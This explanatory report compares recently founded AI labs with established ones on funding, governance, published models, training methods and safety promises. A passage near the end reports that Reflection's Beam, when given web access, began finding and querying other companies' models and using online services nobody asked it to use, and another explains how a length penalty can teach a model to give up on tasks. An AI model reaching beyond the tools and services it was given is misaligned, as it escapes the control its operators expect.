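# Do New AI Labs Differ from Established Ones in Models, Data and Safety Commitments?

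## Which labs are new, and what would count as a real difference

A new lab, or "neolab" in the press, is a company founded in 2024 or later to build general-purpose AI or try a new route to it. The incumbents are OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, which many of the new labs' founders left. Mint's *These billion-dollar AI startups have no products, no revenue & eager investors* describes the new labs as startups that put long-term research ahead of immediate profit. It adds that a large subset of top researchers think models like ChatGPT and Claude have hit a dead end, which the leading companies dispute.

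Many founders say their lab will be safer or more open than established labs, or will build something technically different. These are separate claims, and a lab could live up to only one of them.

### Six labs and what they have released

*The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* (2026), by the forecasting company FutureSearch, compares six labs with famous founders and at least a billion dollars each.

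| Lab | Founders and their background | Start | Money raised | Released by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence (SSI) | Ilya Sutskever and Daniel Levy (OpenAI), Daniel Gross (investor, earlier at Apple) | June 2024 | About $8 billion | Nothing |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Mira Murati and other OpenAI veterans | February 2025 | $2 billion, plus an undisclosed sum from Nvidia | Tinker (a customization service) and three Inkling models |
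| Reflection AI | Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou (Google DeepMind) | March 2024 | At least $2 billion | One model, Beam |
| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun (Meta) | Late 2025 | Just over $1 billion | No model reported |
| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver (Google DeepMind) | November 2025 | $1.1 billion | No model reported |
| Discovery Loop | Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals (Google) | August 2026 | $1.2 billion | No product; early results to a few companies |

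Some of the funding figures are uncertain. Nvidia and SSI announced their partnership in July 2026 without financial terms. The $5 billion figure, well over half of SSI's total, comes from an unnamed person briefed on the deal, according to CNA's *Nvidia to invest $5 billion in Ilya Sutskever's AI startup, source says*. For Reflection, FutureSearch gives a total of about $4.6 billion, which includes a March 2026 round at a $25 billion valuation. The Straits Times' *Nvidia-backed start-up Reflection unveils open AI model to rival China offerings* (2026) still described that round as under discussion in October 2026, so the firm figure is the $2 billion that Reflection raised in October 2025. Thinking Machines was close to raising another $5 billion in November at a $40 billion valuation, but the deal had not closed, according to *Инвесторы удвоили ставку на Thinking Machines Lab* (2026), a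 Russian report that relays Business Insider.

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has deliberately released nothing. On its website, it describes having "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", meaning an AI that outperforms people at most intellectual work. Nvidia invested after getting unusual access to SSI's "closely guarded" research, according to Verdict's *Nvidia to invest billions in Ilya Sutskever’s AI venture*, but the public has had no such access. Gross left for Meta in July 2025 and Sutskever became chief executive, according to i-SCOOP's *Safe Superintelligence*.

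Thinking Machines has the longest public record of the six. In October 2025 it opened Tinker, which lets customers adapt an existing model to a narrower job. It released its first model, Inkling, in July 2026, and *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026) announced a smaller version on 30 July. Its newest model, Inkling 2 Small, came out on 5 November. The lab has lost several of its founders. The Daily Upside's *Nvidia Partnership Hints at Big Ambitions for Former OpenAI Tech Chief's Startup* reports that Andrew Tulloch went to Meta and that Barret Zoph and Luke Metz returned to OpenAI. Lilian Weng announced her departure in the summer of 2026, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026).

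Reflection's founders both worked on DeepMind systems. Laskin led reward modelling for Gemini, and Antonoglou co-created AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players (eWeek, *Ex-DeepMind Staff Raise $2B to Challenge China's AI Edge*). The company announced Beam on 5 October 2026, and Deutscher (2026) reported its release on 16 October in *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes*.

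The other three labs have disclosed much less. AMI Labs had 12 employees when it raised its money in March 2026, and its chief executive, Alex LeBrun, said it would work much like a research lab before moving into products, according to DT Next's *Meta’s former AI chief’s startup valued at $3.5 bn*. Ineffable's start could be dated to November 2025, when the entrepreneur Geordie Rose set up the company, or to January 2026, when Silver became a director after leaving DeepMind. Kahn (2026) found both dates in British company records, as described in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*. Discovery Loop had a team of 43 when it closed its first funding round on 2 December 2026, according to CNA's *Ex-Google chief scientist Jeff Dean's AI startup Discovery Loop raises $1.2 billion*. Dean gave no launch dates and named no products, according to Infobae's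 *Jeff Dean, exjefe científico de Google, recaudó USD 1.200 millones* (2026).

None of the six labs was started by people leaving Anthropic, but some other companies were. Behnam Neyshabur and Harsh Mehta, for example, left Anthropic to start Mirendil, which aims to speed up research in biology and materials science, according to The Decoder's *Ex-Anthropic researchers launch AI startup Mirendil to tackle scientific research*. Six famous labs are also a poor sample of new labs as a whole, and nobody agrees on how many there are.

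*What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026) reports that The Economist counted 29 neolabs founded over two years, which had raised $23 billion in total. It also reports that less than 35 per cent of the labs (ten at most) had released a commercial offering, and that slightly more than half had published code, often as research demonstrations. Radical Ventures' *The Rise of the NeoLab* counts more than 40 labs and $40 billion over three years. The investment firm Leonis Capital counts 119 labs and $94.3 billion since 2024, according to Sina Tech's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026), but its list includes robotics and AI for science. Both firms invest in startups, and Radical Ventures co-led Discovery Loop's round, so neither is disinterested. The Economist's figures are the most conservative of the three, and the shares of labs with a product or published code are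 probably more useful than the totals.

### Why companies from 2023 belong in the comparison

Differences in age complicate a direct comparison of new labs with established ones. By early December 2026, Inkling had been public for less than five months, and Beam's weights for seven weeks. If Reflection lacks a safety document that Google DeepMind has, the company might have a different attitude to safety, or it might just not have had time to write one.

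xAI (now SpaceXAI), the French company Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek all started in 2023 and can help separate these explanations. Each has released several generations of models, so there is a record of what it promised and what it then did. If all three had caught up with the incumbents' safety practice within three years, gaps at the new labs would look like a result of being new. If the 2023 entrants still lag, time alone does not close the gap. The comparison is loose, since three companies under three governments differ in more than age, but it is better than assuming that every missing document was left out deliberately.

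### How a language model is made

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. The function's adjustable numbers are called parameters, or weights, and training is the process of setting them.

Pretraining is the first stage of training and uses by far the most text. The developer runs trillions of tokens through the model and compares each prediction with the actual next token. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, so a probability of 90 per cent gives a penalty of about 0.1 and a probability of 1 per cent gives about 4.6. The training software then adjusts all the parameters slightly to lower the penalty. Reflection pretrained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens, according to Mynavi News' *米Reflection AI、501BのオープンウェイトAI「Beam」*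 (2026). A pretrained model can continue almost any text, but it makes a poor assistant. It may well respond to a question with five more questions, because lists of questions are common in its data.

Post-training makes the model usable. It often starts with supervised training, in which people or another model write good answers to many requests, including refusals of dangerous ones, and the developer trains the model to imitate them. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. Reflection used 10,500 Nvidia chips for four weeks to generate more than 100 million attempts, or about four minutes of one chip's time for each. The scoring matters a great deal because the model learns whatever earns points. For Inkling 2 Small, many coding tasks had an AI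 grader that assessed how the model approached the problem as well as whether its code passed the tests, according to Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026).

Two labs can differ at one stage of training and be similar at the next. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that Thinking Machines built Inkling from scratch instead of modifying another company's model, but that the final training phase used data generated by existing open models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI. "Trained from scratch" accurately describes Inkling's pretraining, but how much of the finished model's behaviour came from elsewhere is still unclear.

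A model has open weights when its developer publishes the parameters for anyone to download. Users can then run the model on their own machines, study it and retrain it, including to remove its refusals. The training data usually stays private. Because a developer cannot recall weights after publishing them, Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) argues for opening access in stages. The company therefore released Inkling 2 Small with closed weights at first, available only through Tinker, and planned to publish the weights a week later, once outside safety testing was complete.

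A model card is a developer's own account of its model's design, data, tests and limits, published alongside the model. Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) opens with the legal provider's name, the release date, the licence and the intended uses. Cards vary a lot in what they disclose. In *Inkling*, Willison (2026) called the first Inkling card much shorter than what US labs usually publish, and found almost nothing of interest in the accompanying data documentation.

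### Difference and independence

Even if a new lab differs from the incumbents, its safety claims are not necessarily independent evidence. The fact that founders left an established lab to do things differently doesn't show that their claims about safety deserve more trust, though people easily make that inference.

A lab's safety claim is evidence to the extent that the lab would have been less likely to make it if the model were dangerous. If a hypothetical test passes 95 per cent of safe models and 20 per cent of unsafe ones, a pass multiplies the odds that a model is safe by 0.95/0.20, or 4.75. If a lab would publish the same reassurance whatever its tests found, the ratio is 1 and the reassurance provides no evidence that the model is safe, however sincere the founders are.

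If a second tester passes the same model and its mistakes are independent of the first tester's, the odds rise by another factor of 4.75, to about 23 times the original. The second pass adds nothing if the tester uses the same questions and misses the same dangers. Axios describes frontier AI as a single, tightly connected ecosystem in which rivals invest in one another, share cloud providers and hire from the same small pool of researchers, so a new company's safety tests may miss the same dangers as an established company's.

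A lab can differ from established ones and still give outsiders little evidence to assess. SSI has no product and no published model, which makes its organization quite unlike OpenAI's but also leaves almost nothing to test. Dean says each member of the Discovery Loop team is at least ten times as productive as people at other organizations he knows, but the company has not published the measurements.

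Conversely, a conventional lab may let outsiders test its model. Thinking Machines reported that Inkling's results on its internal safety tests were in line with those of other open-weight models, but it also gave early access to Scale AI, Handshake AI, FAR.AI and Apollo Research. How much their work proves depends on what they were free to test and publish, and on who reported the results. Still, outside testers can find things the lab missed, whether or not the model resembles its competitors.

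The evidence needed to show a real difference depends on the kind of difference. A mission statement is weak evidence of a different purpose, because any lab can easily write one. Better evidence would be a rule that the founders and investors cannot easily undo, or a decision to give something up for the lab's stated aim, such as turning down revenue or holding back a finished model.

For models, the evidence must come from a system that outsiders can examine. A new design or training method would count if the lab described it in enough detail for others to check. Different behaviour would also count, because a model that fails on different cases from the established labs' models differs in a way that matters for safety, whatever its architecture. Of the six labs, only Thinking Machines and Reflection have released models that anyone could compare in this way. LeCun's and Silver's labs may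 well have more unusual ideas, but so far these are plans.

Differences in data are harder to establish, because a finished model doesn't come with a list of its training data. A lab would need to publish its sources and their rough proportions, and name any other models that generated some of the material. An outside audit would be even stronger evidence.

Commitments are the easiest of the four to compare on paper. A serious commitment specifies the dangerous capability, the test for it, the result that triggers action, the action, and who decides. A lab could promise more than established labs on every point and still break its promise the first time a test result threatens a launch, so the best evidence is a case where the promise changed what the lab did.

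## What new labs say they are for, and whether such promises last

A new lab usually publishes a statement of purpose long before it has a model to release. Of the six labs, SSI promises to put safety first, Thinking Machines promises users more control, Reflection promises openness, and the other three mainly promise a different technique.

### The founding statements

On its website, Safe Superintelligence (SSI) calls its goal "the most important technical problem of our time". It says it will work on safety and capabilities together, and plans to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead. So SSI isn't promising to go slower than its rivals. The emphasis on speed is a little surprising, because Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* attributes Sutskever's break with OpenAI partly to a wish to prevent overly rapid development. SSI also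 doesn't explain how it would tell whether safety was ahead, or what it would do if safety fell behind.

In its founding statement, Thinking Machines Lab said it wanted to make AI "more widely understood, customizable and generally capable". By July 2026, it described its mission in *The Future Worth Building Is Human* as building AI that "extends human will and judgment". Both statements promise customization and published research. The later one adds a theory of alignment, the problem of making an AI's behaviour match what people want.

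Thinking Machines starts from the observation that much of what people know about their work is local and hard to write down, and it thinks the same is true of their values. A lab that trains one model for everyone has to settle those values centrally, so whoever controls the lab controls them. The company instead proposes "decentralized alignment", in which organizations train their own values into the weights of their own models. It considers prompts too weak for this because they change surface behaviour but not deeper habits. Thinking Machines concedes that a customer could train in harmful values just as easily, and in response it offers research on safer models and better tools for the people making the choices. The theory also suits its business, since the company sells customization through Tinker.

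Reflection AI shares the worry about concentrated power but proposes a different remedy. Its founding statement, *Building Frontier Open Intelligence* (2025), warns that a handful of organizations will control AI if the best models stay closed, and that there is only a "narrow window" to prevent this. The company wants to build open models so good that they become the default choice. The press tends to present Reflection as a Western alternative to Chinese open models, as The Straits Times did in its headline about Beam, but the founding statement mentions neither China nor the West.

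Ineffable's stated mission is superintelligence, and its distinguishing promise is to get there by reinforcement learning, according to Kahn. Silver calls human data a fossil fuel and wants systems to learn from their own experience instead, FutureSearch reports. LeCun has said that nobody will build human-level AI on language models, so AMI Labs works on world models, which learn to predict how an environment changes. Discovery Loop wants to automate research, but FutureSearch points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have both said they are trying to do the same, so the goal alone doesn't set Discovery Loop apart. Keeping a promise about technique also does little to ensure safety, since Ineffable could train entirely by trial and error and still build something dangerous.

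SSI, Thinking Machines and Reflection do not mention human extinction in their statements. SSI comes closest, by implication. At the company's launch, Sutskever said that "safe" meant safe in the sense of nuclear safety, not the "trust and safety" work of internet companies, according to GZERO Media's *What is "safe" superintelligence?*. Thinking Machines describes a political danger: if AI does most valuable work without people, those in power lose their incentive to care about people's needs. Reflection mentions misuse and promises to assess a model's risks before release. Kahn and FutureSearch mention no warnings of catastrophe from the other three labs, though an outsider's summary is weak evidence of what a lab thinks.

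OpenAI has lately given more warnings of catastrophe than the three new breakaway labs, and much blunter ones. In September 2026 Altman called it unacceptable to take "like a 10 per cent chance of killing everybody" by the end of the decade, according to The Business Times' *‘Ill-advised moment’: OpenAI’s Altman rules out 2026 IPO amid AI safety fears* (2026). OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in late November, says the company would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its own future. The comparison is slightly unfair, because all three new labs wrote their statements before public alarm about AI rose in September.

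### Who could change the purpose

Thinking Machines is a public benefit corporation (PBC), as eWeek reported when the lab launched. *AI Governance*, an essay by the investment firm Variant, explains how little this status requires. A PBC's charter names a public benefit, and its directors must weigh that benefit, and the people the company affects, against shareholders' returns. At least every two years, the company must report to its shareholders on how it pursued the benefit, but the report stays private and no outside body has to review it. Shareholders can drop the status by a simple majority vote.

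PBC status does give directors some protection. Variant gives the contrasting example of Craigslist, an ordinary corporation whose founders wanted to keep their site mission-driven. They tried to block eBay, a minority shareholder, with a poison pill, which dilutes an unwanted investor's stake. A Delaware court struck it down in 2010, ruling that directors of an ordinary company can't put a mission ahead of shareholders' returns. Directors of a PBC could defend putting the mission first, but the status doesn't require them to do so.

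At Thinking Machines, Murati's personal control probably matters more than the legal form. The terms of the 2025 funding round gave her one more board vote than all the other directors combined, so they could not outvote her, according to *Thinking Machines Lab CEO Has Unusual Control in Andreessen-Led Deal* (Palazzolo and Mascarenhas). *The new extreme in ‘founder friendly’ deals* (Garfinkle, 2025) reported that the founding team's shares would also carry 100 times the votes of ordinary shares. Founders who owned just 1 per cent of the shares would then have slightly more than half of the votes, enough to keep or drop the public-benefit status. Thinking Machines declined to comment on the reported terms.

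Investors disagree about whether such control is wise. Greg Sands of Costanoa Ventures called it an innovation, because a company that raises many rounds can otherwise end up with a board its investors control. Nnamdi Okike of 645 Ventures objected that a board can't do its job if one founder wins every vote. Both seem right about the effect, since the arrangement protects the mission from investors but not from Murati. It may not last. Garfinkle expects later investors to ask for more traditional terms if a company performs poorly, and Thinking Machines was already negotiating its next round in November 2026.

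SSI says its business model insulates safety from short-term commercial pressure, but it doesn't yet have much of a business model. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked in November 2025 how SSI would make money, Sutskever said the company was just focusing on research and that the answer would "reveal itself". For now, SSI is insulated by having about $8 billion and no customers. By August 2026, some investors were pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product, according to Globes.

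Openness is an unusual promise because a lab can't take back a model's weights once it has published them. Beam's weights will stay public, but Reflection AI's founding statement doesn't oblige the company to publish the next model's. The company says it has found a business model that will let it keep releasing open models, but doesn't say what that business model is.

A little more is known about Ineffable because British companies have to name anyone with significant control over them. Kahn found that Geordie Rose, who set up the company, gave up significant control in February 2026 and left the board in July. The UK government's Sovereign AI fund is a shareholder, according to FutureSearch. That might give the public some say in what Ineffable becomes, depending on the size of the stake and the rights attached to it.

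As far as is publicly known, none of the six labs has a separate body that could replace the directors if the lab drifted from its purpose.

### Shared investors, suppliers and staff

Training a large model takes many chips, and the new labs get both the chips and much of their money from a small group of companies. AMI Labs is not in the table because it needs far less computing power. FutureSearch's median forecast for AMI Labs at the end of 2028 is 0.028 gigawatts, about a tenth of its forecast for SSI.

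| Lab | Notable investors | Computing power |
|---|---|---|
| SSI | Nvidia (July 2026); Alphabet, Google's parent company | Nvidia's newest systems; reportedly Google's chips for early experiments |
| Thinking Machines | Nvidia and AMD (July 2025) | At least 1 gigawatt of Nvidia systems from early 2027; a Google Cloud deal worth billions of dollars |
| Reflection | Nvidia (October 2025) | Rented on SpaceX's Colossus 2 campus |
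| Ineffable | Nvidia, Google and the UK government (2026) | A large cluster of Nvidia chips on Google Cloud (announced in June or July 2026) |
| Discovery Loop | Google (2026) | Google Cloud |

Nvidia has invested in at least four of the six labs. The Tribune's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters* lists Nvidia among the investors in Thinking Machines' 2025 round. NVIDIA (2026) announced the SSI deal on 27 July and said its chips would increase SSI's computing power by an order of magnitude. Globes expects the money to return to Nvidia through SSI's purchases of its processors. Nvidia has also backed established labs. Fortune (2025) reported that in September 2025 Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest in OpenAI in stages, as OpenAI installed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems.

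Nvidia earns more whenever any of these labs buys more chips, so it has no obvious commercial reason to want one to slow down. This doesn't mean that it tells any of them what to do about safety, and because it has stakes in several rivals, it has little reason to favour one. Its ties to SSI also make its judgment of SSI's work less valuable. Nvidia got a private look at SSI's research before investing, but FutureSearch notes that an endorsement from a commercial partner and investor is not an independent expert assessment.

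Google owns Google DeepMind, but it has also invested in Ineffable and Discovery Loop, both founded by people who left Google, and it supplies computing power to both. If one of them overtakes DeepMind, Google will share in the gains. If one of them concluded that DeepMind's safety work was inadequate, saying so would mean criticizing its own investor and supplier. It might well do so anyway, but it would have a reason to keep quiet.

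Reflection depends on a competitor more directly. It rents its computing power from SpaceX, which also owns xAI, whose models compete with Reflection's. The lease runs month by month, and either side can end it on 90 days' notice, according to FutureSearch. SpaceX could therefore cut Reflection off, although it would lose $1.8 billion a year in rent. The rent is $150 million a month, so the $2 billion that Reflection raised in October 2025 would cover about 13 months if spent on nothing else.

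The new labs also hire from the companies they hope to differ from. By February 2025, Thinking Machines had recruited about 30 researchers from top labs, 20 of them from OpenAI, according to Contrary Research. Five of the seven people Ineffable calls cofounders, including Silver, came from DeepMind. Reflection, which grew from about 60 people in autumn 2025 to about 230 a year later, says members of its team worked on Gemini, AlphaGo and ChatGPT. SSI, a company of about 50, looks like an exception. FutureSearch could identify only two people there who had been senior staff at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

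People also move from new labs back to established ones. In January 2026 Zoph, Metz and the researcher Sam Schoenholz proposed that Murati give Zoph the final say over technical decisions at Thinking Machines. Contrary Research reports that within about a week Murati had replaced Zoph as chief technology officer and the three who made the proposal were at OpenAI. Although Murati may be able to win any board vote, the lab had lost four of its six co-founders by the end of the summer: Zoph, Metz, Tulloch and Weng.

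Former employees of an established lab may have valuable knowledge of exactly where its safety work is weak. But they may also overlook the same problems it does, and some will want to stay on good terms with a company that might hire them again.

### What happened to earlier promises

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit, and *Introducing OpenAI* promised research "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". That promise lasted a little over three years. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm under the nonprofit's control and capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money. The nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but most of the staff threatened to quit and he was back within days, in what Fortune (2024) called a failed mutiny. In October 2025 OpenAI removed the cap and turned the for-profit arm into a public benefit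 corporation (PBC). The nonprofit kept about a quarter of the shares and the right to appoint the PBC's board. OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026, although Altman has since ruled one out before 2027, according to The Business Times. The nonprofit still has formal control, but the events of 2023 showed how hard that control is to use against a chief executive whom staff and investors support.

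Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 as a public benefit corporation (PBC). In 2023 it set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members are neither employees nor investors and can elect a majority of the board. Anthropic kept the trust when it went public in November 2026. The trust's members may not directly hold the company's stock, and its power has no end date but can be amended, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (October 2026). On almost everything else, the seven co-founders control 50.1 per cent of the vote through a jointly held company. That control ends once the jointly held company has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days. Anthropic's structure has so far held up better than OpenAI's, but its early restraint has not lasted. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023),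 it said it held back some research because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". FutureSearch now describes Anthropic as the top lab of 2026. Anthropic may see no contradiction, since it argued in the same document that safety research needs access to the most capable models.

xAI gave up its legal promise fastest. Elon Musk founded it in Nevada in March 2023 as a benefit corporation, a form similar to a PBC, and said its aim was to understand the true nature of the universe. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had dropped the status by May 2024, about 14 months after its founding. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time for abandoning its nonprofit mission. xAI merged with Musk's social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX bought the combined company in February 2026, a few months before its own stock market listing. Whether xAI has kept to its original purpose is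 almost impossible to judge, because nearly any AI research might help someone understand the universe.

None of this proves that the founders stopped believing in their promises. OpenAI said in 2019 that it needed far more money than a nonprofit could raise, and a lab that can't afford chips has little influence over how AI develops. A company can also change its structure and still act on its purpose. OpenAI says that in September 2026 it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, even though this set it back against competitors. Altman also said that OpenAI would focus on safety concerns instead of going public in 2026. A company that cared only about returns would have been less likely to do either.

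That defence is reasonable up to a point, but the account of the pause comes from OpenAI itself, and outsiders can't easily tell how much OpenAI gave up by pausing. The bigger problem is that a constraint matters most when the people in charge no longer want to keep their promise. Once a lab has removed the constraint, everyone else has to rely on its leaders' intentions, even if those are as good as ever.

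Three companies are a small sample, and all three became very large. Labs that stayed small may have found their promises easier to keep. Even so, the record suggests that the sincerity of a new lab's founders is a poor predictor of what the lab will be doing in five years. Knowing who could stop the founders from changing course is more useful. Under the reported terms, nobody on the board of Thinking Machines could stop them.

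### Does SSI still plan to release nothing before superintelligence?

SSI's promise is now under this kind of pressure. According to Marketing AI Institute, the company launched with a plan for a "straight shot" to superintelligence, which implied working in secret for years and releasing only a final, safe product.

In November 2025 Patel asked Sutskever whether SSI still planned the straight shot. "Maybe," he replied. He still saw merit in staying out of the market, where competition forces companies into difficult trade-offs, but he gave two reasons SSI might change course. Superintelligence could take a long time to build, and he saw a lot of value in having the most powerful AI out in the world where people can see it. He thought essays about future AI don't have the same effect, because even most people who work on AI can't imagine what it will be like. He said he now placed more importance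 on releasing AI incrementally and in advance, and that this might affect SSI's plans.

Sutskever also said that any plan, including the straight shot, would involve gradual release. He was describing how SSI would introduce a superintelligence once it had one. He compared such a system to a very bright 15-year-old who knows little at first and learns each job by doing it. He left open whether SSI would release weaker models first.

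SSI has not announced a change since then. In July 2026 it still described itself as a "straight-shot" lab in NVIDIA's announcement. In August Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides has invested in SSI, said the company would launch its first model within days, according to Globes. But by 14 November SSI had released no model, product, paper or public demonstration in its 29 months, and FutureSearch (2026) put the chance of any release or announcement before the end of the year at 5 per cent.

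SSI's default plan is still to release nothing before superintelligence, but this is no longer a firm commitment. If Sutskever is right that people need to see powerful AI to prepare for it, releasing an earlier, weaker model could serve the lab's purpose better than releasing nothing, and outsiders would finally have something to test. It would be more worrying if SSI released a model because its investors wanted a product. Outsiders would struggle to tell which motive was behind a release unless SSI published its reasons and safety evidence with the model.

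## How the new labs' models are built

Thinking Machines and Reflection are the two labs whose models outsiders can examine. Both build transformers, the type of network behind almost every current language model, and divide much of the network into small sub-networks called experts, as the leading Chinese open models do.

### How Inkling processes a token

A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and passes it through a stack of layers. Inkling has 66 layers and vectors of 6,144 numbers, according to Raschka, who writes detailed guides to model designs. In each layer, a step called attention first brings in information from earlier tokens. A feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately. In an ordinary "dense" model, every token passes through all the parameters, so a larger model needs more computation for each token.

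A mixture-of-experts model weakens that link. It replaces a layer's feed-forward network with many smaller ones, the experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) gives Inkling 975 billion parameters in total, of which 41 billion, about 4 per cent, work on any one token. The first two layers are dense. In each of the other 64, a token goes through these steps:

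1. A small network called the router gives each of 256 experts a score between 0 and 1 for how well it suits the token.
2. The router adds a small correction, called a bias, to each score and picks the six experts with the highest totals.
3. Those six experts process the token's vector, and so do two shared experts that work on every token.
4. The model adds up the eight outputs, giving more weight to experts with higher scores.
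5. The result joins the token's vector, which moves on to the next layer.

The bias keeps the router from sending all the tokens to a few experts. Without it, an expert that gets many tokens early in training improves faster, so the router sends it even more, and the others learn little. The training software repeatedly lowers the bias of experts that get too many tokens and raises the bias of those that get too few. Older models instead added a penalty for uneven loads to the training objective, which interfered with learning to predict text.

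This balancing method comes from DeepSeek-V3, a model that DeepSeek published in December 2024. Thinking Machines Lab says that Inkling's mixture-of-experts design "largely follows" that of DeepSeek-V3, and the differences are small. Both models choose from 256 experts for each token, but DeepSeek-V3 picks eight and Inkling picks six. DeepSeek-V3 also has one shared expert, whose output it adds at full strength, whereas Inkling weights the outputs of its shared experts together with those of the chosen six.

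### What Thinking Machines changed

Inkling differs more in its attention, the mechanism by which a model compares each token with earlier ones and draws most on those that match best. This takes a lot of computation in a long document. DeepSeek-V3 compares each token with all the preceding text in every layer, and saves memory by compressing what it stores. Inkling limits 55 of its 66 layers to the most recent 512 tokens, while the other 11 cover the full text, which can be up to about a million tokens long.

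A transformer also needs some signal of word order. DeepSeek-V3 uses the common method, which rotates some of the numbers by an angle that depends on a token's position. Inkling learns an adjustment to each match, based on the distance between the two tokens and on their content. Thinking Machines found that this worked better than rotation and also worked better on longer texts. Raschka found a limit that is easy to miss in the announcement but visible in the model's published configuration. Even in the 11 full-length layers, the adjustment covers only 1,024 tokens. The model can still use older text, but it has no explicit signal of how far back that text is.

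Inkling also blends the vector at each position with those at the three positions before it, at four points in every layer. These short convolutions let the network combine neighbouring words with little computation.

Inkling's handling of images and sound is the difference most closely tied to the lab's purpose. Thinking Machines wanted a model that could do the background reasoning for a system in which people work with an AI by voice and video in real time. Unlike DeepSeek-V3, which takes only text, Inkling also takes images and audio, though it answers only in text. It cuts images into squares of 40 by 40 pixels, turns audio into a chart of how loud each pitch is over time, and feeds both through the same layers as text.

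It is unclear how much these changes improve the model. Raschka notes that Thinking Machines published no experiment isolating the effect of the short convolutions, and would like to see such tests for the position method too. Some of the changes aren't unique to Inkling. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) describes another open model, which finished pretraining on 5 November, within four months of Inkling's release. Like Inkling, it has two shared experts, a mix of local and full-length attention, and short convolutions spanning four tokens. Marin's developers might have borrowed from Inkling, or both might have drawn on the same research.

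### Beam and its four weeks of trial and error

Reflection's Beam has 501 billion parameters and uses 23 billion for each token. It handles only text, and Reflection trained it to work with up to a million tokens at once, according to Mynavi News' *米Reflection、オープンウェイトAI「Beam」発表 中国製モデルに推論効率で挑む* (2026).

TecnoAndroid's *Reflection Beam, il modello open da 501 miliardi che consuma meno* (2026) describes several features that keep training stable, all of them engineering improvements to a familiar kind of model. Reflection spread the work so evenly across the model's experts that the busiest handled only 1.04 times the average load. The network rescales values as they enter and leave each part of a layer, and it gives later layers less weight so that their contributions don't pile up. A gate controls how much of each attention result gets through, as in Marin.

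Reflection focused more on reinforcement learning. Its four-week run on Nvidia's GB300 chips used nearly a million training environments, according to Help Net Security's *Reflection’s Beam trails top open models on coding tests*. The run produced about three times as many attempts as Inkling's, which made over 30 million. Across training, evaluations and experiments, Reflection used about 1.3 billion sandboxes, which are isolated computers where a model can run code without affecting anything else. The company says scores were still rising when the run ended.

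Reflection trained its Beam model with a penalty for each unnecessary token. Co-founder Antonoglou told Marshall (2026) that this is hard to get right, because if a team applies the penalty naively, the model will "just learn to not solve the task".

An invented example shows why. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and every thousand tokens deducts 0.02. An attempt that uses 40,000 tokens and succeeds half the time earns 0.5 points on average but loses 0.8, for a net score of −0.3. Giving up at once scores 0, so training would favour giving up. If the model improves enough to succeed nine times in ten, the same attempt averages +0.1, which is better than giving up. Antonoglou says that with enough reinforcement learning, a model learns both to solve the task and to stay brief. According to TecnoAndroid, Beam's answers at first got shorter while its scores improved, then grew longer again,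 and the extra tokens brought further gains.

Beam also picked up abilities that Reflection hadn't trained directly. Its browsing scores rose during a phase that included no browsing tasks. When it had web access, it started finding and querying other companies' language models, and it used online services to read documents. Help Net Security recommends logging this behaviour before giving Beam access to a network. Nothing suggests this behaviour did any harm, but it shows how a model trained on results can find methods nobody asked for. Every lab that trains this way has the same problem, including the established ones.

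### The two models beside their rivals

Raschka gives the sizes below for Kimi K2.5, and CNA's *Nvidia-backed Reflection unveils first AI model to take on Chinese open models* gives them for GLM-5.2, made by the Chinese company Z.ai. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026) gives them for Muse Spark Open, which Meta released on 15 October, a day before Beam's weights were released. The last column compares the number of parameters each model uses per token with Beam's, which is a rough guide to how much computation each model needs.

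| Model | Developer | Total parameters | Active parameters | Share active | Active, relative to Beam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | Thinking Machines | 975 billion | 41 billion | 4.2% | 1.8 |
| Beam | Reflection | 501 billion | 23 billion | 4.6% | 1.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 3.2% | 1.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 744 billion | 40 billion | 5.4% | 1.7 |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta | 816 billion | 42 billion | 5.1% | 1.8 |

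A reader could not tell from the table which labs are new. All five models use between 3 and 6 per cent of their parameters for each token, and Inkling and Muse Spark Open use almost the same number of parameters per token.

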